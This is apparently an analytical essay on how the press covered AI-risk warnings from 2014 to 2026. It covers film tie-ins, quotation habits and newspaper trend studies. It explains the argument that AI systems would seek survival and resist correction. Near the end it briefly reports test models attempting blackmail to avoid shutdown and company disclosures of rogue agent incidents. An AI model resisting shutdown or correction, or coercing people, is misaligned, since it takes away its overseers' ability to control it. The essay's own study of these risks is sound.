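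| The Independent, op-ed | Four scientists | Warning, with *Transcendence* as peg | Hawking in headline | Self-improvement | An expert co-wrote it | Partly |
| Business Insider on the *Age of Ultron* trailer | Writer | Film | Hawking, Musk | Misstated as malice | No | Partly |
| BBC, Hawking interview | No film | Warning | Hawking | Self-improvement | Yes | No film |
| Time Out on *Ex Machina* | Critic | Film | Hawking | None | No | Partly |
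| City AM on *Ex Machina* | Critic | Film | Hawking, Musk | None | No | Partly |
| Kemp on *Ex Machina* | Critic | Film | Hawking | Self-improvement | No | Partly |
| TheWrap on *Ex Machina* | Critic | Film | Hawking | None | No | Partly |
| A24's trailer for *Ex Machina* | Distributor | Film | Musk, Hawking, Gates, Page | None | No | Partly |
| Sherman in Fortune | Writer | The debate, with *Chappie* as an example | Gates, Hawking, Musk | Self-improvement | Quotes five | No |
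| NBC News on *Chappie* | Reporter | Film | Hawking | Goals | Yes | No |
| Fletcher on *Chappie* | Writer | Film | Musk, Hawking, Bostrom | None | No | No |
| TheWrap, trend feature | Writer | Several films | None of the three | None | Yes | Mixed |
| Popular Science on *Age of Ultron* | Writer | Film | Bostrom | Goals | Yes | Partly |
| Medill on Russell's talk | Reporter | Warning | Russell | Goals | Heard him speak | Partly |
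| CNET, 2016 | Writer | Neither | Musk | Goals | Yes | Mixed |

Four of the fifteen items explain the danger from an AI's goals, and in each case the writer had interviewed an expert or listened to one. None of the seven items without an expert explains it. Interviews may not be the reason, since a writer with more space can both call a professor and describe a thought experiment. But the pattern fits Sofge's complaint about reporters who interviewed nobody. TheWrap did interview a professor of AI for its trend feature, but it printed his thoughts on Siri and didn't explain the danger.

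### What survived

Headline writers cut the most, and the articles themselves often kept more of the argument. Gizmodo named only Hawking in its headline on the scientists' op-ed, but the article credited all four and reprinted the whole passage on machines that repeatedly improve their own design. Alex, who credited Hawking alone, also quoted the scientists' lines about weapons nobody can understand and whether anyone can control AI in the long run. Copying was quick and easy, and it kept more of the argument than paraphrase did. Business Insider's writer, for example, introduced an accurate quotation with the false summary about malicious programming.

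Copying also explains how a critic could report self-improvement without hearing from an expert, though no writer in the table reported the argument about goals that way. Hawking gave the BBC his reason for worrying alongside his line about the end of the human race, so a critic who quoted a little more of him included the reason too. Kemp did this, and so did Sherman, who wrote that machines might redesign themselves fast enough to "leave biological evolution in the dust". But none of the three stock quotations, about nukes, the demon and the end of the human race, mentions a machine's goals, so a reporter working from old clippings could have read all three without coming across Bostrom's argument. Musk's remark about the spam filter did contain it, but that remark never became a stock quotation.

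### What went missing

The argument about goals is also harder to shorten. *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage's (2015) review of Bostrom's book in the journal *Futures*, divides the argument into two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. For example, a machine as clever as Einstein could have the sole goal of counting the blades of grass in a yard. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to share some intermediate goals, such as staying in existence, keeping their final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources.

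Neither claim is very alarming alone. A highly intelligent machine that only counts blades of grass sounds harmless, and so does one that seeks resources if it will use them for something people like. Together, the claims imply that a machine with a slightly wrong goal would compete with people for resources and resist correction. Explaining this takes about a paragraph, and a critic who has 300 words and must also summarize the plot is unlikely to include it.

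The coverage also lost the researchers' uncertainty about timing. Researchers who gave dates usually gave them as odds. *The Doomsday Invention*, the New Yorker's profile of Bostrom (Khatchadourian, 2015), reported that the computer scientist Richard Sutton saw a 25% chance that AI would arrive by 2030 and a 10% chance that it never would. In Bostrom's own poll of researchers, the median answer was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050. Forecasts for narrower abilities could be badly wrong. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that describing the content of an image would need another cycle of basic research, which he expected to take at least 20 years. A month later Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs. Poggio replied that it only associated objects with words and didn't understand the picture.

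Critics who wanted a film to seem urgent exaggerated the warning by leaving out the odds, as City AM did in its line about slaughter. Writers who wanted to calm readers tried to refute the warning, and both groups treated it as a forecast. Brundage complained that "mischaracterizations" of Bostrom and his endorsers "abound in the media", citing op-eds that tried to debunk Musk and Gates by listing what AI couldn't yet do. Bostrom had allowed that highly intelligent machines might be decades away, but he argued that making them safe could take so long that the work should start anyway.

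The call for research was the least dramatic part of the message and the easiest to leave out. In its review of *Ex Machina*, The Independent called it "ironic" that the film opened in the month when Hawking and others signed an open letter. It described the letter as a warning, although the signatories had mainly asked for more research. Sherman reported Musk's $10 million gift, but explained only that the money would help humanity "navigate the waters of change". Little in the films resembles a research programme. Deon and Tony Stark switch on their machines before they think about safety. Hawking, in answers that the Future of Life Institute reposted in October 2015, asked people to start the research "today rather than the night before the first strong AI is switched on".

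The coverage also left out the best objections. Bostrom models the rate at which a machine's intelligence grows as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Once the machine does most of the work on itself, each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence while difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. If difficulty rises as fast as effort, intelligence grows at a constant rate.

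A good critic would ask what happens to each half of the fraction, and Brundage collected three who did. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a collection of many separate skills, so no project could race ahead of the rest of the world by improving just one thing. Katja Grace, a researcher who had studied the book closely, found surprisingly little evidence that putting more money into a technology makes it improve much faster. Yoshua Bengio suspected that progress might become so difficult that machines would stop improving, and he took the bigger brains of whales and elephants as a hint that size isn't enough. These objections address Bostrom's argument, unlike the observation that robots in 2015 could barely open doors. Bengio gave his to Sofge, whose articles on AI were one-sided but contained some of the better science in the coverage.

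### Why Bostrom came third or not at all

Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover* listed Gates, Musk and Hawking as the people who had joined Tegmark "in the headlines". Sherman named the same three. Fletcher named Bostrom, after Musk and Hawking, but didn't say what Bostrom thought. Even the scientists' op-ed doesn't name Bostrom, though it mentions his institute.

Bostrom was easy to leave out, most obviously because he was less famous. A critic could mention Stephen Hawking without introducing him, but had to explain who Nick Bostrom was. Musk's line about nukes came from a tweet recommending Bostrom's book, so reporters who quoted only that line left out the work Musk wanted people to read.

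Bostrom's caution was admirable in a philosopher, but it also gave reporters less to quote in headlines. Khatchadourian called the book "a dense meditation" and described Bostrom as a cartographer rather than a polemicist, someone who rarely makes concrete predictions. Bostrom writes in the book, "Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong," and adds in an endnote, "I don't know which ones."

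Bostrom also had some reason to be wary of being associated with films. He told Khatchadourian that the subject had traditionally belonged to cranks, popular media and science fiction, and that academics stayed away for fear of being taken for crackpots. Appearing in a review of a robot thriller would have done little to help him make the subject respectable. But AFP, public radio and Popular Science all interviewed him, so his wariness can explain only part of his absence. Most reporters probably never looked for him because they already had a quote from Hawking.

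A blogger who reviewed an Economist cover story on AI in May 2015 agreed with the magazine that people were too frightened, but also thought that Gates, Hawking and Musk were right to be concerned. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: Rise of the Machines"*, the blogger complained that "the prominence of their voices leads people to miss the subtler themes". Fletcher's article shows that naming Bostrom would not have been enough to fix this. Of the items in the table, only the Popular Science article gives both his name and his reasoning, and its writer had talked to him.

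### Two camps

Sherman presented Gates, Hawking and Musk as "one camp", then quoted five people from another, which held that "doomsday concerns are overblown". This was a common way to organize an article about AI in 2015. The format is fair to readers only if both camps are answering the same question, and most of the five people Sherman quoted in the second camp were answering a different one.

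The economist David Autor was writing about jobs, and argued that machines struggle to replace workers because people know how to do many things that they can't put into words. The ethicist Deborah Johnson discussed who is responsible when a military drone chooses a target. The computer scientist Michael Littman called it unrealistic to expect computers to start "suddenly waking up and turning on us". That is a fair criticism of many films, but Hawking worried about machines improving themselves and Bostrom about their goals, and neither worry depends on a machine waking up. Only the other two of the five addressed the warning itself. Jeff Hawkins, who ran a machine intelligence company, flatly denied that there would be an intelligence explosion, at least in the coming decades. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research didn't think that people would lose control of AI because, he said, "we will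 be very proactive". Horvitz and the others who signed the open letter were asking for that kind of proactive effort.

Reporters had contrasted Horvitz with Gates, his company's co-founder, in stories about AI. Horvitz objected to this on 10 April 2015, the day *Ex Machina* opened in America, when he appeared with Russell and Tegmark on the radio programme *Science Friday*. Galef (2015), in *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday*, reported that all three emphasized how much they agreed. Horvitz said that he and Gates had since discussed the subject at length, and that the stories that presented them as opposites rested on "over-interpretation and amplifications of some words". Both thought the issues needed attention. Horvitz also said that he was largely optimistic about what AI would do for humanity.

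An article that divides people into two camps cannot accurately place someone who holds both views. Horvitz had in fact been interested in the long-term question for years. As president of the main professional society for AI, he had organized a meeting at Asilomar, in California, partly to discuss it. Most of the researchers there doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, according to Khatchadourian, but they asked for more technical work before anyone judged the danger.

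Galef was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which wanted the public to see a consensus. That consensus was fairly thin, since people can agree that a risk deserves study while disagreeing about how likely it is. Oren Etzioni, who had called the fear of AI a "Frankenstein complex", told Khatchadourian that many of the disagreements "come down to what time scale you are thinking about". Dividing the experts by time scale would have been more accurate than dividing them by hope and fear. The press wasn't solely responsible for the division. Khatchadourian thought Bostrom's book had helped create the polarized atmosphere that made a middle position hard to take.

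### The case against using films

Bostrom identified good-story bias in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He asked readers to suppose that television, films and novels shape their sense of which futures are realistic. Futures that make good stories would then feel familiar and seem likelier than they are, while sudden extinction, which few films show, would seem far-fetched. To correct for this, he proposed raising one's estimate of dull futures and lowering that of exciting ones.

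This argument was conditional, and Bostrom offered no measurements to support it. He admitted that the data on how people misjudge risk were ambiguous. He also didn't say how large the adjustment should be, and a future can be dull and still be unlikely. But the argument is a sound warning about where intuitions come from, and The Hindu's inference from the films of 2015 to the state of AI is an almost perfect example of the problem.

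Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, wrote in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that more than half the time, when he raised the subject of advanced AI, the first reply was about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing from Fictional Evidence*, dates the essay to October 2007. Yudkowsky had coined the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*.

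He complained that people treat the films as precedents, though he didn't accuse anyone of believing them. Somebody hears about a very clever AI and asks, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?", as if the war had really happened. A novelist or screenwriter has to choose one course of events, and can't write that the hero's weapon was a sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%. The details they add make the story more vivid but also less likely to come true.

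Yudkowsky also explained that it matters where a discussion starts, because most of the work in answering an open question goes into finding the few answers worth considering. He measured this work in bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Picking one future from 2<sup>100</sup> takes 100 bits, and the first 98 narrow the field to four. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped those 98 bits and is arguing about the last two. The numbers are only an illustration, but even an expert who answers no has spent time on an idea that nobody had a reason to raise.

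Journalists, he wrote, asked him whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, and the question alone was enough to turn the conversation towards who would win a war between people and machines. Several experts in the 2015 coverage also gave sensible answers to questions that came from film plots. Gregory Dudek had to say whether robots would become evil, and the researchers in the studios' magazine had to say whether an AI like Ultron could rule us.

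Yudkowsky's evidence came mostly from his own conversations, and some of the psychology he relied on, about how glimpsing a word can shift people's judgments, has since held up poorly when other researchers repeated the experiments. But he did catch himself treating fiction as evidence. In an argument about brain implants, he defended a character in a Vernor Vinge novel by saying the man had lost most of his hardware, then remembered that the character was fictional.

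Films could also discredit a warning, because readers who thought it came from a film would see no need to consider the reasons for it. TechRadar suggested that Hawking had got his ideas from the cinema, and SiliconANGLE joked that he had.

In a 2017 interview with Andrew Anthony of The Observer, Tegmark said, "I think Hollywood has got us worrying about the wrong thing," and called the fear of conscious, evil machines a red herring. In the version that the Otago Daily Times reprinted, the next sentence gives the real worry as "not malevolence but incompetence". This reverses his argument and must be a slip for "competence", because Tegmark goes on to say that a superintelligent AI would be very good at attaining its goals. The newspaper also illustrated the article with a still from *Blade Runner 2049*, above a caption about the myths that make it hard to see AI clearly.

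### Hawking and the "Terminator Conversation"

In the summer of 2015 Hawking began taking questions on Reddit, and a teacher of AI asked him about the problem. The teacher's classes always ended up in what the teacher called "The Terminator Conversation". The teacher would tell students that the media had exaggerated the danger, and that the real trouble was software that ruthlessly optimizes a function people wrote and behaves unpredictably in unusual cases. But students argued back, citing reports that presented Hawking and Musk as believers in "evil AI".

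Hawking's answers came out in October, and he sided with the teacher. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he replied, in the text the Future of Life Institute published, and he agreed that the media often misrepresented what people said. He gave the example of someone who bears ants no ill will but runs a hydroelectric project. If there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, "too bad for the ants". Two years later Tegmark told Anthony the same story, including the dam, so the two men evidently shared material.

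Two other people asked why a machine would want to survive or compete, since it hadn't evolved. Hawking answered that a designed machine could have any goal, but that an extremely intelligent one would probably want to survive and gather resources to achieve that goal, a point he credited to the researcher Steve Omohundro. Hawking, whom the press quoted most, had given the BBC only the point about self-improvement in December 2014. He had now explained both parts of the argument about goals in plain language and corrected the films.

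### The case for using them

The teacher's question can also be read as support for films. The Terminator Conversation started from a wrong idea, but it got the class talking, and the teacher said they always enjoyed it. I. J. Good, who proposed the intelligence explosion, thought it "curious" that the idea so seldom came up outside science fiction, and said it was sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. For decades, fiction was one of the few places where anyone discussed the idea.

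A film can also get the subject into pages that would otherwise have no room for it. Arts sections don't normally commission articles on instrumental convergence, but editors in 2015 had to cover *Age of Ultron*, and Popular Science used it to explain four ways of shaping a machine's goals. Films can make an abstract problem easier to picture, too. Ultron's peace plan and Chappie picking up knives because his rule mentions only guns are both clearer than the phrase "misspecified goal".

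Bostrom uses stories himself, although he told Khatchadourian that he dislikes science fiction. His book opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl as their protector. They put off learning how to tame an owl until they have one, because finding an egg looks so difficult. He also talks about genies, and once illustrated the risks of a question-answering machine with the time-travelling DeLorean from *Back to the Future*. He can't object to stories as such, but he chose the owl to fit an argument, while a studio chooses a plot to fill cinemas. He also admits ignorance in the fable, which Yudkowsky thought no storyteller could do, by writing that "it is not known how the story ends."

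The last argument for citing films is that a writer can correct them in the same article, as the scientists did with *Transcendence* in The Independent.

### Which case the table supports

Reports that mentioned no new film were not clearly better, which suggests that the new films were not what trivialized the warnings. The BBC's report on Hawking was better than most of the reviews, but it didn't discuss goals. Other writers who responded to the interview used ideas common in films without mentioning a film. Dowe (2014), in *Is Stephen Hawking right?*, summarized the question as whether thinking machines "will take over from us". The introduction to *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, an AI expert's reply to Hawking, includes the line "We won't ever be silicon slaves", although Hawking's remarks to the BBC were about humans being superseded, not enslaved. Yudkowsky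 may well be right that old films had shaped what people expected a warning about AI to mean, in which case leaving out *Ex Machina* would have changed very little.

Whether an item explained the danger depended more on the kind of article than on whether it involved a film. Of the fourteen items that involve a film, seven give some mechanism for the danger, and four of those explain goals. Only one of the four reviews of *Ex Machina* gives a mechanism, while the other three mention Hawking or Musk without explaining the danger. This is unsurprising, since a review's purpose is to judge the film.

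A film's own message was a poor guide to whether the coverage explained the researchers' argument. *Chappie* contradicts the warnings more than any other film in the table, yet NBC's reporter used it to introduce the paperclip machine. *Ex Machina* is closer to what worried the researchers, but most of its reviewers didn't explain their argument. A film that contradicts a warning may help a little, because it gives the reporter a reason to set out the other side.

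The claim that articles corrected the films they mentioned needs the most qualification. The scientists' op-ed corrected *Transcendence* but didn't explain why a real machine would do harm. Readers who are told that a film is wrong will keep picturing it unless the writer gives them something else to picture. In June 2015 the Telegraph ran an article with the phrase "not just Hollywood fantasy" in its headline about the threat from AI. It included an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, who suggested that an AI told to keep people safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". Brundage later borrowed the example for his review.

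## Whether the coverage brought AI risk into the mainstream

In December 2015, Joel Achenbach wrote in the Washington Post that Bostrom's worries had "gone mainstream". In the text reprinted by The Week, he called this "as much a story about media relations as it is about technological change". He saw Max Tegmark as the person "driving the conversation". Tegmark had put together the scientists' op-ed and persuaded famous people to support the Future of Life Institute, which then had no paid staff. The reprinted text mentions two Hollywood actors on the institute's board and compares AI anxiety to the whine of a flying saucer in a 1950s Hollywood film, but it doesn't mention any of the new AI films.

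The institute recommended an article that attributed much of the concern to the institute's own publicity. In *Who's In Control?*, Conn (2015) called the article balanced but complained that the press often overlooked more immediate questions, such as how much damage a simple error in an algorithm could do.

Achenbach's evidence that AI anxiety was "mainstream" was that nobody could go to a technology conference without hearing about it, but people who attend such conferences are a fairly narrow group. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, wrote that for years the claim that AI could cause human extinction "stayed largely absent from the floor of the U.S. Senate". Both can be right, because an idea may reach conferences and newspapers long before many politicians will repeat it. If the films of 2014–2016 helped, they most likely did so at the earlier stage.

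### Thirty years of the New York Times

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed the New York Times's coverage of AI from January 1986 to May 2016. Horvitz is the Microsoft researcher who had objected when reporters set him against Bill Gates. The two researchers searched more than 3 million articles and kept every paragraph containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", just over 8,000 in all. Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic it was, and marked any hopes or concerns it expressed.

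One of those concerns was loss of control, for which the researchers gave "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios" as examples. So within two years of its release, *Ex Machina* was well known enough for researchers to use it in describing a category. But they could place a paragraph in that category even if it didn't mention the film.

The share of the newspaper's articles that discussed AI was lowest in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Among articles about AI, the share that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from its 1980s level.

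That last result rests on little data. The researchers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, an average of fewer than eight a year, so a few articles could noticeably change a year's figure. Because such mentions were rare, the researchers counted a concern if just one of the three workers marked it. When they tested this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs were counted by mistake. Requiring two workers to mark the concern removed the mistakes but missed 41% of the genuine cases. The increase is probably real, but "more than triple" is a rough measure.

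The rise in coverage also began more than four years before *Transcendence*. Fast and Horvitz called its cause unclear, but noted that the rise followed progress in neural networks and a front-page story about the Asilomar meeting, which Horvitz had helped to lead. One of their examples, a 2009 article, describes computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to "loss of human control". The newspaper was reporting the idea before Hawking, Musk or any of these films made it famous.

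The results on science fiction are mixed. The link between AI articles and the keyword "science fiction" was strongest in the early 1990s. For 2010–2015, the keywords most closely tied to AI included "driverless vehicles", "start-ups" and "doomsday". But the role of AI in fiction became a more common theme in AI articles over time. Both could be true if the newspaper wrote more about AI films and also much more about real AI.

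The paper has charts but no separate figures for the film years of 2014, 2015 and 2016. It quotes a 2015 article about why "people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking" worry. The researchers also trained a program to recognise loss of control in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 and found a similar trend, which suggests that the trend wasn't limited to one newspaper. The Reddit result doesn't show what caused the trend, because Reddit users also read the news and go to the cinema.

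### Five newspapers, year by year

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, covered a shorter period but more newspapers: USA Today, the New York Times, the Los Angeles Times, the New York Post and the Washington Post. They found 2,485 articles containing "artificial intelligence" between January 2009 and September 2018, and coded a random sample of 399, drawn from each year in proportion to its number of articles. The yearly sample sizes below are calculated from the counts and percentages they give for each year's leading topic. The last column scales these up to estimate the yearly number of articles across all five newspapers.

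| Year | Articles in sample | Leading topic | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 8 | Business (2) | 50 |
| 2014 | 10 | Business (6) | 60 |
| 2015 | 24 | Science and technology (11) | 150 |
| 2016 | 67 | Business (28) | 420 |
| 2017 | 123 | Business (51) | 770 |
| 2018, to September | 142 | Business (43) | 880 |

Coverage more than doubled in 2015, when most of the films came out, as one would expect if films mattered. But it nearly tripled in 2016, when there were fewer big AI films, and it kept growing. A film such as *Chappie* can explain a month or two of heavier coverage, but probably not the growth that continued into 2017. Science and technology led only in 2015, and a sample of 24 articles is too small to show why.

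Science fiction was the main topic of 15 of the 399 articles, while threats were the main topic of 34. Chuan and colleagues also rated how specifically each article discussed the risks it mentioned. Job losses, privacy and misuse scored fairly high, but threats to human existence scored low. The low score matches the film coverage, in which writers often reported that AI might end humanity without explaining how, and suggests that the habit wasn't confined to film reviewers.

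### Why these counts can't isolate the films

Neither team recorded why editors ran stories when they did, so the data do not distinguish an article timed to the release of *Age of Ultron* from one prompted by a Musk speech. A film review can also count as an article about AI. If a critic mentioned Hawking, the review could raise the figure for loss of control even if reporters wrote nothing extra about AI risk.

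Both samples also leave out City AM, Time Out, NBC News and the film websites, where many of the pairings of films and warnings appeared. To measure the films' effect, researchers would have to count articles week by week around each release, excluding reviews, and compare the counts with those from the weeks after a speech, an open letter or a technical advance.

Neri and Cozman's *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence* (2020) analysed Twitter from 2007 to 2018 and found that people mostly associated the risk of AI with existential risk, an association that became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. The paper attributed this to public statements by experts, since no AI disaster had occurred to prompt it. Musk spoke at MIT that quarter, and Hawking gave his BBC interview. *Transcendence* had left cinemas months earlier, and *Ex Machina* hadn't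 opened yet. Other AI films opened in American cinemas that quarter, including *Autómata*, about robots that escape their built-in safety rules, and *Big Hero 6*, a children's film whose robot is a nurse, but neither prompted Musk's or Hawking's remarks.

A magazine profile excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Why Elon Musk And Other Big Thinkers Are Worried About The Threat* also dates the moment Musk's views "first went viral" to the MIT talk. This is fairly good evidence that films did not start the wave of concern, but weaker evidence about whether they kept it going in 2015.

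In Britain, the phrase "existential risk" took longer to catch on. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a news database for articles that used the phrase together with AI. She found about 200 in British newspapers between 2007 and June 2023, and more than 2,000 in all English-language news, where interest picked up from around 2017. This probably understates the coverage of 2014 and 2015, because the search would miss reports that quoted Hawking on the end of the human race but didn't use the phrase. She noticed Musk's name appearing more often from 2015. Some tabloids had already linked AI risk to film before Hawking's warnings and the films of 2014–2016, calling Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk the centre for "Terminator studies" when it was set up in 2012.

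### Rival explanations

Writers at the time had other explanations for the attention. In December 2014, Luke Muehlhauser's article for the World Economic Forum attributed the media "buzzing" to Musk's and Hawking's comments and Bostrom's book, without mentioning a film. *Diary of a doomer*, an AI safety researcher's memoir, also says the book "did get the conversation started". The book influenced the press mostly through endorsements by Musk and by Gates, who supplied a quotation for its back cover.

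Progress in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, best explains the overall growth in AI coverage. Both lasted for years, and the progress gave reporters products and contests to write about. It explains the coverage of risk less well. According to *Diary of a doomer*, reporters wanted to hear from the field's three leading figures, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and all three played down the danger. Other researchers dismissed Russell, who was worried, as a representative of old-fashioned AI. This left more room in the press for warnings from Hawking and Musk.

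The Future of Life Institute helped fill the gap, and Achenbach was right to stress its work. Within about a year of its founding, it had organised the Puerto Rico conference and the open letter and found famous supporters. But although Tegmark could recruit Hawking to sign an op-ed, he could hardly have kept editors interested for years if AI had stopped improving.

In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) traced how "prestigious" commentators came to present AI as an existential threat between 2014 and 2018, and how their warnings entered British, American and European policy documents. He considered their knowledge of AI "questionable". His account supports Achenbach's view that fame mattered, and shows that some officials had noticed the subject well before the Senate did.

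### What Musk's money changed

Musk's $10 million gift in January 2015 had a clearer effect than most of these causes, because it let the institute fund research on making AI safer. The young organisation was soon "doling out Elon Musk's money", as Achenbach put it. The open letter had asked for more research, and within days the gift provided money for some of it.

Musk's gift also gave journalists a fact they could report without judging whether he was right. Achenbach listed it with Hawking's and Gates's concern among the things "people will tell you", and HuffPost cited it as a reason to take AI seriously in a list published with the promoters of *Terminator Genisys*. A large donation shows that the donor is serious, but it isn't evidence that a machine would resist being switched off. Most reports that mentioned the sum didn't explain what the researchers would study.

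Musk's gift may explain why some of the attention lasted, but not how it began, since his and Hawking's best-known warnings came earlier. *Diary of a doomer* dates the arrival of these concerns in mainstream machine learning to 2016, when researchers published the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and held the first workshop on the subject at a leading conference. It doesn't credit the gift for the paper or the workshop, but both belonged to a field that the gift was helping to establish.

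In December 2015 Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and others announced a $1 billion non-profit called OpenAI, partly because they were worried about AI. Seven years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought AI far more news coverage than any film had. Nerlich found this ironic. If the worries of 2014 helped to create OpenAI, their greatest effect on the news may have come through ChatGPT rather than the warnings themselves.

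### Without the films

Most of the events behind the coverage would still have happened if studios had released no AI films between 2014 and 2016. Bostrom's book, Musk's remarks, Hawking's interview, the conference, the open letter and the gift didn't depend on a film. The scientists' op-ed might have appeared later or under another title, but Tegmark had already made most of its argument in his essay for Edge. Hawking's BBC interview and the open letter received wide coverage, some of it alarming, when no new film was available.

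The films' main contribution was probably repetition. Lichtenberg describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people meet it, whatever the evidence. A cascade can spread true warnings as well as false ones. Reviewers of *Ex Machina* put Hawking's sentence in front of people who read about films and might have skipped an article about computer science. Each review added little, but together the many reviews helped make three or four quotations familiar.

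Without the films, some of the better explanations would also not have been written, including the Popular Science article that used Ultron to introduce Bostrom's ideas about controlling an AI's goals. The pictures in the coverage might have changed less than one would expect, because editors used *The Terminator* (1984) even when no new film was showing.

The films of 2014–2016 probably spread the warnings further and kept them in circulation longer, but likely did not bring AI risk into the mainstream. Their effect was probably small compared with that of progress in AI and the fame of the people giving the warnings. Nobody has counted the articles in a way that could show how small it was.

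AI risk also seemed to be entering the mainstream more than once. *Diary of a doomer* recalls thinking in the middle of the decade that concern about AI was finally "going mainstream", but says that hope faded and adds, "This pattern would repeat." Colleagues stopped mocking the concern and instead politely changed the subject.

### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund compared coverage on 18 popular news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India, in the six months before and after the release. They collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, just over sixfold, although they call the increase tenfold in the abstract.

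The researchers used software to label each sentence about AI by the kind of situation it described. The share of sentences about somebody warning of something tripled, and the share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The researchers also read a sample of 200 danger-related sentences from each period and found that the share presenting AI as the source of the danger rose from about a third to about two-thirds.

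Much of this danger had little to do with extinction. Ryazanov and colleagues attributed the change largely to fraud, abuse and similar misuse, along with vaguer worries about AI in general. About 1.9% of articles mentioned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, both before and after the release. Because total coverage grew so much, the number of these articles still rose from 15 to 100.

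In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) looked at English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of 16,312 articles that reported some harm or risk from AI, 7.24% (about 1,200) mentioned existential risks, and half mentioned risks to society, such as job losses and election misinformation. The percentages are approximate because a language model did most of the labelling and made a fair number of errors. Based on these figures, existential risk seems to have been a regular subject in the news by 2024, but a minor one compared with jobs or privacy.

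The debate had also changed. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and on interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. It identifies three main debates, including whether to slow AI development down or speed it up. Few people in the 2015 coverage had proposed slowing down, and Scott Alexander wrote that people worried about AI risk and people sceptical of it both opposed a ban on research.

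### Incidents, resignations and laboratory reports

By then reporters no longer needed a film as an occasion to write about AI risk, because real failures gave them one. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used 2,724 articles from the AI Incident Database about 529 incidents that occurred between January 2017 and June 2023, or about five articles per incident. The database collects reports of many kinds of AI failure, most of them far less serious than human extinction.

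AI companies now publish some of these failures themselves. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026. The press also covers laboratory experiments. Stone's 2025 article on models that tried blackmail to avoid being turned off was about test results, although its headline still began with science fiction. Such reports give journalists a real machine whose behaviour experts can examine, which the films couldn't. But many of them come from companies that choose what to disclose and when.

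Resignations now do much of what film premieres once did for the press, providing a date, a central character and a conflict. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI a year later, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", his post passed 100 million views within days. Leike's had drawn 6.1 million, and Sharma's about 1 million in two days.

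Lichtenberg thought Coxon's argument was much the same as the earlier ones, so he looked for the difference in the audience. Opposition to data centres had grown quickly during 2026, which gave people a local reason to distrust AI companies. Senior colleagues also backed Coxon in public, and within about two days Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Lichtenberg added the availability cascade as a less flattering explanation, and warned that the number of views didn't make Coxon more credible than Hinton. His account, which gives films no role, is plausible, though a handful of resignations can't show which cause mattered most.

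The change is visible even in the film press. In May 2015 TheWrap approached AI through Hollywood's "growing obsession" with it. *‘Will AI Kill Us All?’ Is the Wrong Question to Ask* (Cheng, 2026), an analysis for the same site, began with an Anthropic employee's departure and went on to regulation. A public radio segment ten days later reversed the earlier practice of using films to introduce AI risk. In *Cineplexity*, Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026) started from the current fear of AI and revisited decades of killer machines in the cinema, which they said "feel more real than ever".

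Critics of the warnings still bring up the same films. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* accuses AI executives of relying more on "the popular images of Terminator and The Matrix than on facts" when they say their products could wipe out civilisation. Executives do have an interest in making their products sound powerful, but the charge applies much less to people who give up their jobs to issue a warning, and it doesn't address the laboratory results.

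### The films of 2026

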